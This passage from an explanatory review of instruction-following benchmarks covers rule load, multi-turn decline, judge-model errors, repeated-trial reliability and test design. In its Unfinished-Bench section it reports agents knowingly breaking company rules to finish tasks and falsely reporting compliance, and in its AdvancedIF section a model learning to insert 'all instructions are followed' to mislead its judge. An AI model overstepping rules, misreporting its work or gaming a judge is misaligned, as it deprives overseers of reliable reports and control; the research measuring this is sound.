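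The judge model, gpt-oss-120b, wrongly rejected 11.5% of responses that another model had written to comply. A flawless model would therefore score about 88% with one instruction and, if the judge's errors are independent, about 69% with three. This lowers the scores throughout a conversation but doesn't explain why they fall from the first turn to the last. Some of the fall could be due to models no longer seeing the earliest instructions, because Canaverde and colleagues cut off the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. That can't explain the last row of the table, since every instruction there was at most 15 turns old.

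The 63% in the third row overstates the harm of adding instructions gradually. Replies had to follow one instruction at the start of the conversation and three at the end, so the all-satisfied rate would have fallen even in a short conversation. A fairer comparison is between conversations at the same turn with three instructions in force. Models still did worse when the instructions had arrived one at a time than when they had all come at the start. Distance from the reply can't be the reason, since the instructions that came later were closer to it.

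Earlier replies that ignore a new instruction could act as bad examples, as they did in VerIFY, but that fits only part of the evidence. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old instruction with a new one, the success rate returned to its first-turn level, even though the model had written all the earlier replies before seeing the new instruction. The rate then often fell faster than it had after the first turn. Models seem to follow an instruction well when it has just been given, whatever came before, but the earlier replies may make them less likely to follow it in later turns.

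Spreading requirements over several turns can also lower performance on the main task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split the instructions for tasks such as coding and arithmetic into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. The 15 models averaged 90% with the full instruction at the start and 65% with the pieces spread over turns, even though each conversation counted the model's best attempt. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations. The researchers found that models guessed the missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it too much. They also tested the models with all the pieces in one message, to check that the drop came from the turns and not from the rewording.

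### Length, number, position and turns

Most of these tests change several things at once. By the tenth turn of MMMT-IF, for example, most conversations contain more text and all six instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed every instruction when one was in force and 74% of them when six were, so much of the decline over 20 turns may be due to the number of instructions.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a CLAUDE.md file to tell the coding agent Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked", which it never did unprompted. Over 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, McMillan varied one thing at a time: the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule (five places), whether the instructions were split over several files, and whether a second file forbade comments inside functions.

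None of these changes had a detectable effect. For length and the contradictory rule, the data favour no effect by odds of between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1. For position and splitting, McMillan only failed to find an effect, which is weaker evidence. The rule was also trivial, and 500 lines is short compared with everything else a coding agent sends to the model. Still, the result counts against the common advice to keep such files short or to put the important rules first.

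Compliance depended more on what the agent was writing than on changes to the file. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. For a model that starts at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, fifteen more functions would reduce the odds to $19 \times 0.944^{15} \approx 8$ to 1, or 89%. The actual decline was less regular, and much of it occurred in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis. Compliance differed by 26 points between two tasks with similar numbers of functions, far more than any change to the file produced.

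LongGenBench, an older benchmark in Kutomanov's survey, produced a similar result. Models had to write very long texts with particular content at particular places, and they departed noticeably from the instructions after writing about 4,000 tokens. Continuing to follow a rule while writing may therefore be harder than finding it in a long prompt.

These comparisons come closest to changing only one thing:

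| What changes | Study | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | McMillan | One rule at the top of the file | No detectable effect |
| Length of each item | Chen and colleagues | Number of items to process | Similar success at 136 and 326 tokens per item |
| Position | McMillan | File of 250 lines | No detectable effect |
| Number of instructions | Canaverde and colleagues | First turn of the conversation | Lower all-satisfied rate with three than with one |
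| Timing of instructions | Canaverde and colleagues | Turn, and three instructions in force | Worse when they arrive one at a time |
| Number of turns | Laban and colleagues | Requirements of the task | 90% in one turn, 65% over several |

Of the factors in this list, length hurts performance least, although neither study of it used very long prompts. A study by Wang and Sun, also in Kutomanov's survey, more clearly separates the effect of length from that of the number of items. Models read a stream of updates to named values and had to report the latest value of each. With input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two names and less than 5% of the time with 46. The task is retrieval, but the pattern matches what Chen and colleagues found when models had to process many items.

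An instruction's position may matter more when it also changes the kind of text the instruction appears in. In one experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instructions 26% of the time when the instructions appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. A model may treat a tool description as reference material rather than as an order. Across the four placements tested, however, an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its placement.

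### Rules in documents and rules from the user

Companies keep many of their rules in documents, where agents have to find them. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 65 office tasks in invented companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A prompt might ask the agent to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. One of those emails could ask for an employee's dismissal, and only the handbook would show whether the sender has the authority to order it. Programs check an average of 12.7 requirements per task, including that the agent did nothing the handbook forbids.

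Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting every requirement in 36.2% of trials. If each requirement were equally hard and misses were independent, that would mean it met each one about 92% of the time. Allowing one miss per trial would then raise the pass rate to about 75%, and Panavas and colleagues report that allowing one miss did roughly double the leading scores. Much of the low pass rate therefore comes from small chances of missing each requirement compounding across the whole set.

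Finding the relevant text in the handbook is probably not the agents' main difficulty. The median handbook has about 15,000 tokens, and all the models Eliav tested recalled nearly every fact at that length. Panavas and colleagues saw agents lose details of rules over long tasks, which averaged about 30 tool calls. But agents also broke rules when they had the relevant information. For example, they carried out a required check and then acted against its result, or let an unauthorised request in an email override the handbook.

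*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure in 97 scenarios where an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. For example, it has to send a set of payments, but one still lacks a required second signature. Each scenario has one version where the rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and another where the user states it in the request. In both versions, the agent should do the rest of the work, stop and report. A program checks whether the agent touched the protected item.

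Twelve open models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in the document and in 4.7% when it came from the user. Lee and colleagues also ran every task with persistence, meaning the prompt told the agent to finish the work and the software sent it back to work whenever it stopped early. With persistence, the rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5%.

Forgetting explains little of this. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the text of the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used one of its work tools. A judge model read 98 such violations and found that in 89% of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. The sample covers only tasks on which the agent had complied without persistence. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for going ahead.

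Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to the user's instructions than to rules they find in their environment. Developers have some reason to want this, because anyone can plant a command in a web page or a file. That reason does not extend to a company procedure that the task itself refers to, which the user in these scenarios had no power to waive.

Two other differences between the versions could account for part of the gap. When the user states the rule, the request also identifies the items it covers. In the other version, the agent must connect a line in a document with a missing signature on a screen. Some violations look like failures to make that connection. In 37 of 178 sampled violations, from both versions, the agent carried out the forbidden action as a test or by mistake.

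The other difference is that when a run gets long, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary but keeps the user's first message word for word, so only a rule from a document can get lost. Summarization was probably rare, because the median run without persistence used 255,000 input tokens over 18 calls to the model, or roughly 14,000 per call, well within what current models can handle. With persistence, the figure was about 23,000 per call.

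Lower authority is therefore the best explanation for most of the gap, but some models show little gap. Without persistence, six of the twelve models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in at most 6.2%. Gemma 4 31B broke 66% of the rules when they were in documents and 1.5% when the same rules came from the user, while GLM 5.3 broke 0.5% of those in documents and none from the user. The test included no closed models, so it doesn't show which group the leading commercial agents belong to.

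A developer whose model belongs to the first group can copy the most important rules into the request, but has to know in advance which ones will come up during the task. Checking the agent's final report afterwards is not enough, because in 12 of 20 sampled violations, Gemma 4 26B's report falsely stated that it had complied.

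## How scoring methods and repeated trials change the result

If an agent's own report can't be trusted, someone or something else has to check its work against the rules. For one Aperica reply, that means working out which of the twelve rules apply to the query and whether the reply follows each of them. A judge model that receives the whole list in one prompt is therefore also doing a multi-instruction task. It can skip or misread a rule, just like the model it is checking, and its errors affect the published score.

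Most published scores are based on one reply to each prompt. A pass shows that the model can follow the instruction, but not that it would do so again if the prompt were rerun or reworded.

### What verifiers and judge models can check

A verifier runs separate code for each instruction, so it checks a word limit the same way whether the prompt has one rule or forty. But it can check only what code can measure, which leaves out most of the Aperica rules.

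A verifier can also apply its rule to the wrong text, as when Mittal's verifier counted dashes in arithmetic working as bullet points. Sometimes the prompt is at fault. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model compare IFEval's prompts with the code that scores them. Many of the prompts it flagged were indeed flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them before running their own tests. The best models now fail only about 20 of IFEval's prompts, so a few faulty ones could change the ranking at the top. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looks for the hardest cleaned-up benchmark on which a model makes no mistakes. Faulty items matter even more under that standard, because one wrong answer key would make a perfect score unattainable.

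Judge models can assess tone and content, so tests with realistic instructions often depend on them. AdvancedIF, for example, uses a judge for up to 20 criteria per conversation. InFoBench, another benchmark in Kutomanov's survey, splits 500 complex requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions for GPT-4 to answer. Splitting makes each verdict simpler, but the judge can still get it wrong. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that judges are biased by the position and length of an answer and favour their own text.

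### GPT-4o as a judge

Harada and colleagues measured how far a judge can be off by scoring ManyIFEval responses both with their verifiers and with GPT-4o. The all-satisfied rates were:

| Instructions | Verifier | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

With ten instructions, 21.3% of the responses followed every instruction according to the verifier, but the judge passed two-thirds of all the responses. Between five and ten instructions, the rate fell by 36 points according to the verifier and by 16 according to the judge. The verifier's rate at ten instructions matches the rate at which GPT-4o followed every instruction on this benchmark, so GPT-4o, the judge, was probably grading its own responses.

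The four figures also allow a rough estimate of how many violations the judge overlooked. If violations are independent, an all-satisfied rate of 0.574 with five instructions means that the model violated 10.5% of individual instructions. The judge's all-satisfied rate of 0.815 implies only 4.0%, so it overlooked about 62% of the violations. The same calculation for ten instructions gives 14.3% and 4.1%, or about 71% overlooked. These estimates assume that the judge never rejected an instruction the model had followed. If it did, it overlooked an even larger share. The rise from 62% to 71% suggests that the judge, like the model, does worse with more instructions, although two data points are weak evidence.

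This test was unfavourable to a language model judge because many of ManyIFEval's instructions involve counting, which a program does perfectly and a language model often gets wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model. The comparison is a good reason to use a verifier wherever one exists, but it doesn't show that judges are equally lenient about tone or relevance.

### From errors per instruction to the all-satisfied rate

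A judge can make two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the probability that it passes an instruction the model missed, and $b$ the probability that it rejects an instruction the model followed. If the model's true rate is $p$, the judge will report a per-instruction rate of

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

and, if everything is independent, an all-satisfied rate of $(p')^n$ for $n$ instructions. Suppose a model follows each of the twelve Aperica rules 95% of the time. Four different judges would report:

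| Judge | Misses overlooked ($a$) | Followed instructions rejected ($b$) | Per-instruction rate | All-satisfied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 54% |
| Lenient | 50% | 0% | 97.5% | 74% |
| Strict | 0% | 3% | 92.2% | 37% |
| Lenient and strict | 50% | 3% | 94.7% | 52% |

The first three judges differ by at most about five points on the per-instruction rate but by 37 points on the all-satisfied rate, because small scoring errors compound across instructions just as a model's own misses do. The strict judge passes 97% of correctly followed instructions, so with twelve instructions per prompt, even a flawless model would have an all-satisfied rate of only 69% (0.97 to the twelfth power).

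The last judge's all-satisfied rate is within two points of the true rate only because its two kinds of error cancel out. More than a quarter of the replies it passes contain a violation. If the model improved and followed each rule 99% of the time, the errors would no longer cancel, and the judge would report an all-satisfied rate of 65% when the true rate was 89%.

The judge would also agree with a careful human on about 95% of individual verdicts, but so would a judge that approved everything, because the model follows 95% of the rules. Anyone who uses a judge should therefore measure $a$ and $b$ separately on replies that people have labelled, and include enough violations to estimate $a$.

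### Fifty-seven rules at once

The calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but they can change with the number of rules given to the judge. Liao and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. They simplified each rule to a short phrase, such as "Be warm" or "Do not lie". Six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed 500 exchanges between a user and an AI.

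The researchers ran each judge in two ways. In one, the judge received all 57 rules, returned a verdict on each and then decided whether the response violated the list as a whole. In the other, they called the judge separately for each rule, giving it only that rule and any others needed to interpret it. They repeated every call five times to average out random variation.

In one exchange, an exhausted parent asks for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI gives typical doses and says that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it was given the full list.

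Depending on the judge, the rate of violations changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (65% to 79%), and almost all of these changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were for rules about style, such as being concise or creative. But all six judges also found fewer violations of one of the most important rules for safety, which forbids the model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

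To measure the effect on whole responses, Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on a list of rules differs from the one its separate calls imply. If any separate call finds a violation, the response should count as violating the list. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

The judge models gave different verdicts on individual rules when they evaluated them together rather than separately. Errors in combining those verdicts don't explain the discrepancy, because a judge's overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts in the same response. When the prompt didn't require a verdict on every rule, the judges were also less systematic. Olmo 3 and gpt-oss sometimes focused on one rule and didn't check the rest, while Gemma 4 usually checked only the rules that seemed most likely to have been broken.

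### Which verdict is right

The study doesn't establish which verdict is more accurate, since the Model Spec has no answer key. Seeing the other rules can improve a judgment. A judge that sees only "Be creative" might object to a plain factual answer, but might accept it after also seeing a neighbouring rule about being clear and direct. Liao and colleagues make a similar point about law, where courts read each provision in light of the whole text.

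Some evidence still suggests that long lists cause real oversights. GPT-4o's leniency on ManyIFEval was clearly an error, because the verifiers gave the right answers. Liao and colleagues also report that separate calls produced better results than a single call covering all the criteria on RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark for judges.

Judging each rule in a separate call, however, took 142,500 calls per judge in this study, compared with 2,500 when each call covered the full list. Separate calls also give the judge more chances to fail a response by mistake. If it wrongly finds a violation in 2% of calls, it will fail 68% of flawless responses over 57 rules.

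Such errors could also explain part of the measured inconsistency. If a judge made them independently and at the same rate in both set-ups, its two overall verdicts would differ on 43% of flawless responses. But random errors can't explain why almost all the changes for individual rules went in one direction.

### Training the judge or rewriting the rules

Liao and colleagues tried to make the verdicts agree by training Gemma 4 31B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers and learns from those with above-average rewards. The reward was higher when an answer's verdict on the full list was more likely to match the one implied by the original model's separate calls. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full list but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so it hadn't achieved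 agreement by becoming lenient everywhere. Its reasoning about the full list grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

The training rewards consistency rather than accuracy, so if the original model was too strict about single rules, the trained model will be too strict about the full list. Liao and colleagues accept that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid, and argue that developers should choose deliberately.

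Changing the prompt reduced inconsistency less reliably. Forcing the judge to give a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three of the six models and increased it for two. Adding the Model Spec's ranking of rules also reduced it for three models and increased it for two.

Rewriting the rules worked better, at least for Gemma. An automated process looked for exchanges where the rules were ambiguous and revised the rules to resolve the ambiguity. The two best versions changed 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions stated which rules take precedence and when exceptions apply. Some apparent judge errors may therefore come from gaps in the rules, and those gaps would also make it unclear what a model following the rules should do.

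### What a single pass leaves out

Even a perfect verifier can't tell from one reply how reliable a model is. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a model passes item $i$ on any one attempt. A benchmark of $N$ items, run once, estimates the average of these probabilities. Requiring $k$ passes out of $k$ independent attempts gives a different score:

$$\text{one-try score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \qquad\qquad \text{all-}k\text{ score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^{\,k}$$

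Suppose one model has a 95% chance of passing each item on any try, while another always passes 95% of the items and always fails the rest. Both score about 95% on one try. If an item counts only when the model passes it on all ten tries, the first model scores about 60% and the second still scores 95%.

A company that sends the same system prompt thousands of times a day is in effect using one item repeatedly. It needs $q_i$ for its own prompt, which an average over other people's prompts doesn't provide. Single-instruction scores can therefore mislead even when the company's prompt contains only one instruction.

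Rewording a question is another way to find unreliable passes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that even the most robust models answered some questions differently after paraphrasing. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests each question in at least five equivalent wordings. It classes a model's ability to answer the question as reliable if the model gets every wording right, brittle if it gets only some right, and absent if it gets none right. Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish the brittle cases from the other two.

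### Ten versions of each IFEval item

Dong and colleagues applied this idea to instruction following. Their benchmark, IFEval++, keeps each of the 541 IFEval prompts and adds nine variants. For a request to write a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep, a variant could be:

- the same request in other words
- the same request with an extra, compatible instruction, such as to separate paragraphs with a blank line
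- a similar request with a changed instruction, such as to write around 450 words

Each item has three variants of each type. The extra instruction is a distractor that isn't scored. A model gets credit for an item only if its responses to all ten prompts pass the verifier. The table shows the results for four of the 46 models, in percent. The middle columns require a pass on the original prompt and on all three variants of one type.

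| Model | Original IFEval | Reworded | Extra instruction | Changed instruction or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of any model, losing 17.5 points, or 18.3% of its original score. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, at 61.8%. These percentages are larger than the drops in points because they are relative to each model's original score.

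The ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B came 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval and 7th on the stricter test. One model's lead over it shrank from seven points on IFEval to less than two when all ten prompts had to pass.

Some drop was inevitable, because requiring the model to pass nine more prompts can only remove passes. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten for 66% of items. The actual figure was 78.4%, so its failures were concentrated in certain items. GPT-5 therefore falls between the two models in the 95% example.

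Some of the failures don't show sensitivity to wording, because the changed prompts are harder to satisfy. A request for around 450 words is harder to meet than one for at least 400, and an extra instruction gives the model more to do. GPT-5 lost only 5.5 points from rewording alone, compared with 9.4 from the extra instructions. The difference of about four points is weak evidence that adding instructions makes failure more likely, though the variants also differ in other ways.

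Small changes to a number in an instruction can also affect whether a model follows it. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word-count requirement and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though the second limit is easier to meet. The same model could therefore score differently on a benchmark that uses 600 than on one that uses 610.

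Flawed variants may also contribute to the drop. The researchers screened the variants with a model that caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, and they argue that GPT-5's score shows that most items are valid. But a model fails the whole item if even one variant is impossible. If only 1% of the variants were flawed, about 9% of items would contain at least one, equal to half of GPT-5's drop.

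Because a model's answers vary between attempts, retrying can improve results when a verifier is available. Dong and colleagues let models answer each prompt several times and counted the prompt as passed if any answer passed. Qwen3-4B with three attempts per prompt scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B with one. A developer can use retries to meet a word limit by checking each draft before sending one. For rules about tone, a judge would have to pick the draft, and a lenient judge might pick one that breaks the rules.

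### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

IFEval++ varies the prompt, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also repeats each prompt. Its 544 easy questions come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

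The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they evidently had the abilities the questions require but didn't use them every time.

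A drop of this size is unsurprising because small error rates compound across questions. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four questions in a family right only 89% of the time, even if each were asked just once. The weaker models were much less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

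Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, which excluded the easy questions those models always answered correctly. The results therefore don't mean that leading models fail one easy task in seven. Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Because only 13 of the 136 families are about following formatting instructions or prohibitions, the benchmark is weak evidence about support replies. It does provide good evidence that a model with a high one-try score can still be inconsistent.

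The effective sample is also smaller than 544, because the questions fall into 136 families and models tend to get related questions right or wrong together. Kutomanov cites work showing that ignoring this can make error margins up to three times too small. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a margin of about six points either way, so some of the differences among the top five could be due to chance.

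For a single prompt, ten passes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 74% would pass all ten about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99% takes about 300 runs without a failure. A verifier can score those runs with very little compute, but a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of good replies would reject about three of the 300 even if all of them were good.

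## How to build a test that resembles deployed prompts

A company can run its own prompt 300 times to measure how reliable it is. But if the result is poor, the runs don't show whether the cause is the number of rules, the length of the text or one awkward rule. Finding the cause requires changing one of these while keeping the others fixed. This is hard with real prompts because longer ones usually contain more rules, so most tests of many instructions are either realistic or controlled, but not both.

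### Prompts from working agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses real system prompts from 50 agents, 40 from GitHub, including the coding tool Cursor, and 10 from company workflows. GPT-4o, rather than real users, wrote about 20 user messages for each agent, and people then rewrote them to match real use. The resulting 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 instructions. (The paper calls a whole prompt an "instruction" and each requirement a "constraint".)

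The table shows how often four of the 15 models followed different kinds of instruction, in percent. The last column is the all-satisfied rate.

| Model | Stated plainly | Conditional | Shown by example | All instructions | Every instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8 | 37.5 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5 | 35.6 | 82.7 | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 26.4 |
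| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 36.6 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 19.9 |

GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval, but that score was a poor predictor of its performance on AgentIF prompts. The AgentIF averages don't describe a typical prompt either. If o1-mini had followed each of 12 instructions independently 59.8% of the time, it would have followed all of them in about 0.2% of prompts, but it did so in 26.9%. The prompts must therefore differ widely in how many instructions apply and how hard they are.

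The narrow spread between models is also odd. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was only six points behind the best model on individual instructions. Some of the failures that all models share may come from the test itself. Annotators checked each instruction against the original prompt, but this check doesn't show that a single reply could follow all the instructions together.

Models had the most trouble with conditional instructions. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four models had missed, removed the condition so that the instruction always applied, and reran the prompts. In more than 30% of cases the model now complied, which suggests that it had failed to recognise the condition. The true share of such failures is probably somewhat lower, since any change to a prompt can turn a miss into a pass.

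AgentIF doesn't score a conditional instruction when its condition isn't met, so it can't catch a model that follows the instruction anyway. For example, it would miss a support agent that offers every user a specialist when it should do so only for unanswerable questions.

The six best models almost never followed every instruction in prompts over 6,000 words. Qi and colleagues advise developers to avoid prompts that long and to split up the task. That may be good advice, but the result doesn't show that length causes the failures. Long prompts in the collection can also have more instructions, more tools and harder tasks, and McMillan found no effect when only the length of a file changed.

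No one seems to have published AgentIF scores for newer models by early December 2026, but results on a similar test suggest that these models would score much higher. *Harness-IF* (2026) tests coding agents with an average of about 19 applicable rules per run. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of individual rules and GPT-5.5 followed 83.1%.

### Criteria from experts and maintainers

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts and scoring criteria that experts wrote for 1,645 conversations. Experts also wrote similar criteria for the data used to train the paper's judge model. In one example from that training data, the user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, each under a bold, italic and underlined header, with two trails from the previous answer replaced. A response that got everything right except the italics would fail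 under AdvancedIF's scoring, which uses the all-satisfied rate, the share of responses that meet every criterion.

The conversations fall into three types. The last column of the table is an estimate of how often GPT-5 met each criterion, assuming that misses are independent and that every conversation has the average number of criteria.

| Where the instructions are | Conversations | Average criteria | GPT-5 met all | Estimated rate per criterion |
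|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a single request | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| In the system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 96.8% |

GPT-5 got its lowest score on system prompts, but those conversations also have the most criteria. By this estimate, individual instructions were harder to follow when they came from earlier turns. Published per-criterion rates would show whether that is correct. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports both rates, but only for the single requests.

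GPT-5 averaged 77.9% across the three types, the best result in the original paper. By June 2026, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 had reached 85.0%, according to the benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats, which listed only two models for AdvancedIF.

The experts kept a prompt only if a model failed it, so the benchmark leaves out the many requests that the model handled well. Its figures therefore don't estimate how often a model fails ordinary users, and the benchmark is more useful for comparing strong models.

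AdvancedIF results are also clear evidence of IFEval's limits. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval and 51.4% on AdvancedIF. He et al. then trained it on prompts with similar criteria, which raised its AdvancedIF score to 58.1% but its IFEval score only to 90.0%. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that the training had almost no effect. Early in training, the model also learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge until the researchers added a criterion against them.

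A coding benchmark can use a more natural standard of success. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at the coding company Cognition set out to measure whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a real project and one issue to fix. Hidden tests and criteria written by maintainers then check whether the fix works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

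Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 and kept the maintainer's decision as the standard, which is close to the right one for a company that wants usable code.

A maintainer's decision combines too many factors to isolate the effect of adding instructions. A maintainer can reject a change because the fix is wrong or because it ignores a naming convention, and the overall score is the same. No one varies the number of conventions while keeping the issue fixed, so the score also can't show how many a model can follow at once.

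### Independent rules in meaningless text

Kutomanov gave up realism almost entirely to get control. One of the smallest word-replacement tasks has two rules and a 20-word text. Each target word occurs five times, so one reply gives ten results at known positions.

The task is based on nine criteria for measuring load. Kutomanov considers the most important to be that the rules are independent of each other. Each rule should have exactly one right outcome, which a program can compute, and all rules should be equally hard. Success shouldn't depend on knowledge or on understanding the text. The tester should be able to add rules until success goes from nearly certain to rare, and should generate new tasks at random so that no model can have memorised them. In Kutomanov's assessment, tests like AgentIF and AdvancedIF don't fully meet any of the nine criteria.

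This control lets researchers separate causes that usually occur together. In a third of the 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text, for example by skipping lines or stopping early. This happened more often with more rules, but only because those requests also had longer texts. Once Kutomanov accounted for text length and the share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference. Each doubling of text length multiplied the odds of losing the place by about 11.

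The share of words to be replaced also had a large effect. With eight rules and eight different words in the text, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly. With eight rules and 64 different words, it made nearly all of them correctly, even though the text was longer.

Kutomanov sums up these results as a capacity of about 37 or 38 rules at 95% correct, give or take five or six rules. This does not mean that GPT-4o mini makes 95% of replacements correctly when it has 37 rules.

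Kutomanov's statistical model works in log-odds, a scale on which 0 is an even chance. An overall success rate of 95% requires about 5.0, after allowing for differences between requests. Under the easiest conditions (the start of the answer, a short text and few words to replace), a single rule starts at 18.8. In a list of 37 rules, the list's length subtracts 2.2, and being last subtracts another 0.6. That leaves about 16, or almost certain success.

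The capacity formula instead subtracts the position penalties of all the rules in the list, about 11 in total, from the starting value. The capacity is the number of rules at which the result falls to 5.0. No single replacement depends on all of those penalties. The capacity may still be useful for comparing models, but no one observed 95% success at that number of rules.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show a company what to expect from a real prompt. The Aperica rules all apply to the same short reply, differ in difficulty, and often need a judge, so they break most of the nine criteria. Kutomanov proposes adding a real prompt to the replacement task and measuring how far accuracy falls, which would express the prompt's load as a number of replacement rules. This assumes that a real prompt burdens a model in the same way as extra rules do, and Kutomanov acknowledges that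 nobody has tested this. So far, the full measurement covers only one small model and cost about $6. Kutomanov estimates that it would cost up to $9,500 for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Proving that a set is satisfiable

Any kind of test should exclude sets of instructions that are impossible to satisfy together. Lists of incompatible pairs help, but they miss conflicts among three or more instructions, and the published lists have had gaps. A single response that follows every instruction in a set proves that the set can be satisfied.

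For each of its 1,260 questions, MERA's *IFHardBench*, a Russian benchmark, includes an answer that follows all the instructions. One question asks what the writer does in their free time just for pleasure. The reply must have exactly four paragraphs of three sentences each and exactly 492 characters, must never use the letter "п", and must repeat the last word of the first paragraph somewhere in the last paragraph. Few people could tell at a glance whether such a reply is possible, but the stored answer meets all of these requirements, so a model's failure can't be attributed to impossible instructions.

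A program assembles these answers from sentences that people wrote, and discards a question if it can't find a combination that works. A discarded question may well have had an answer that the program couldn't build, so the benchmark favours sets of instructions that the available sentences can satisfy.

The stored answer shows that a reply can satisfy every formal requirement, but not that such a reply can also be good. In the free-time example, the stored answer moves from cleaning rusty tools to a journey of exactly twenty minutes to being online less often. If quality matters, a person has to write or approve the stored answer.

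MERA also uses the stored answers to test its scoring program. Its developers run each answer through the program, which should pass it, and then damage a passing answer in a specific way to check that the program detects the damage. The same method works for judge models, where it measures how often a judge rejects valid replies and how often it misses a single deliberate violation.

Trying to write a valid reply to a company's own prompt can reveal conflicting instructions before anyone spends money on testing models. For example, nobody could write one for Aperica's cooking question, because the two layers of the prompt require different refusal sentences.

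### A worked design

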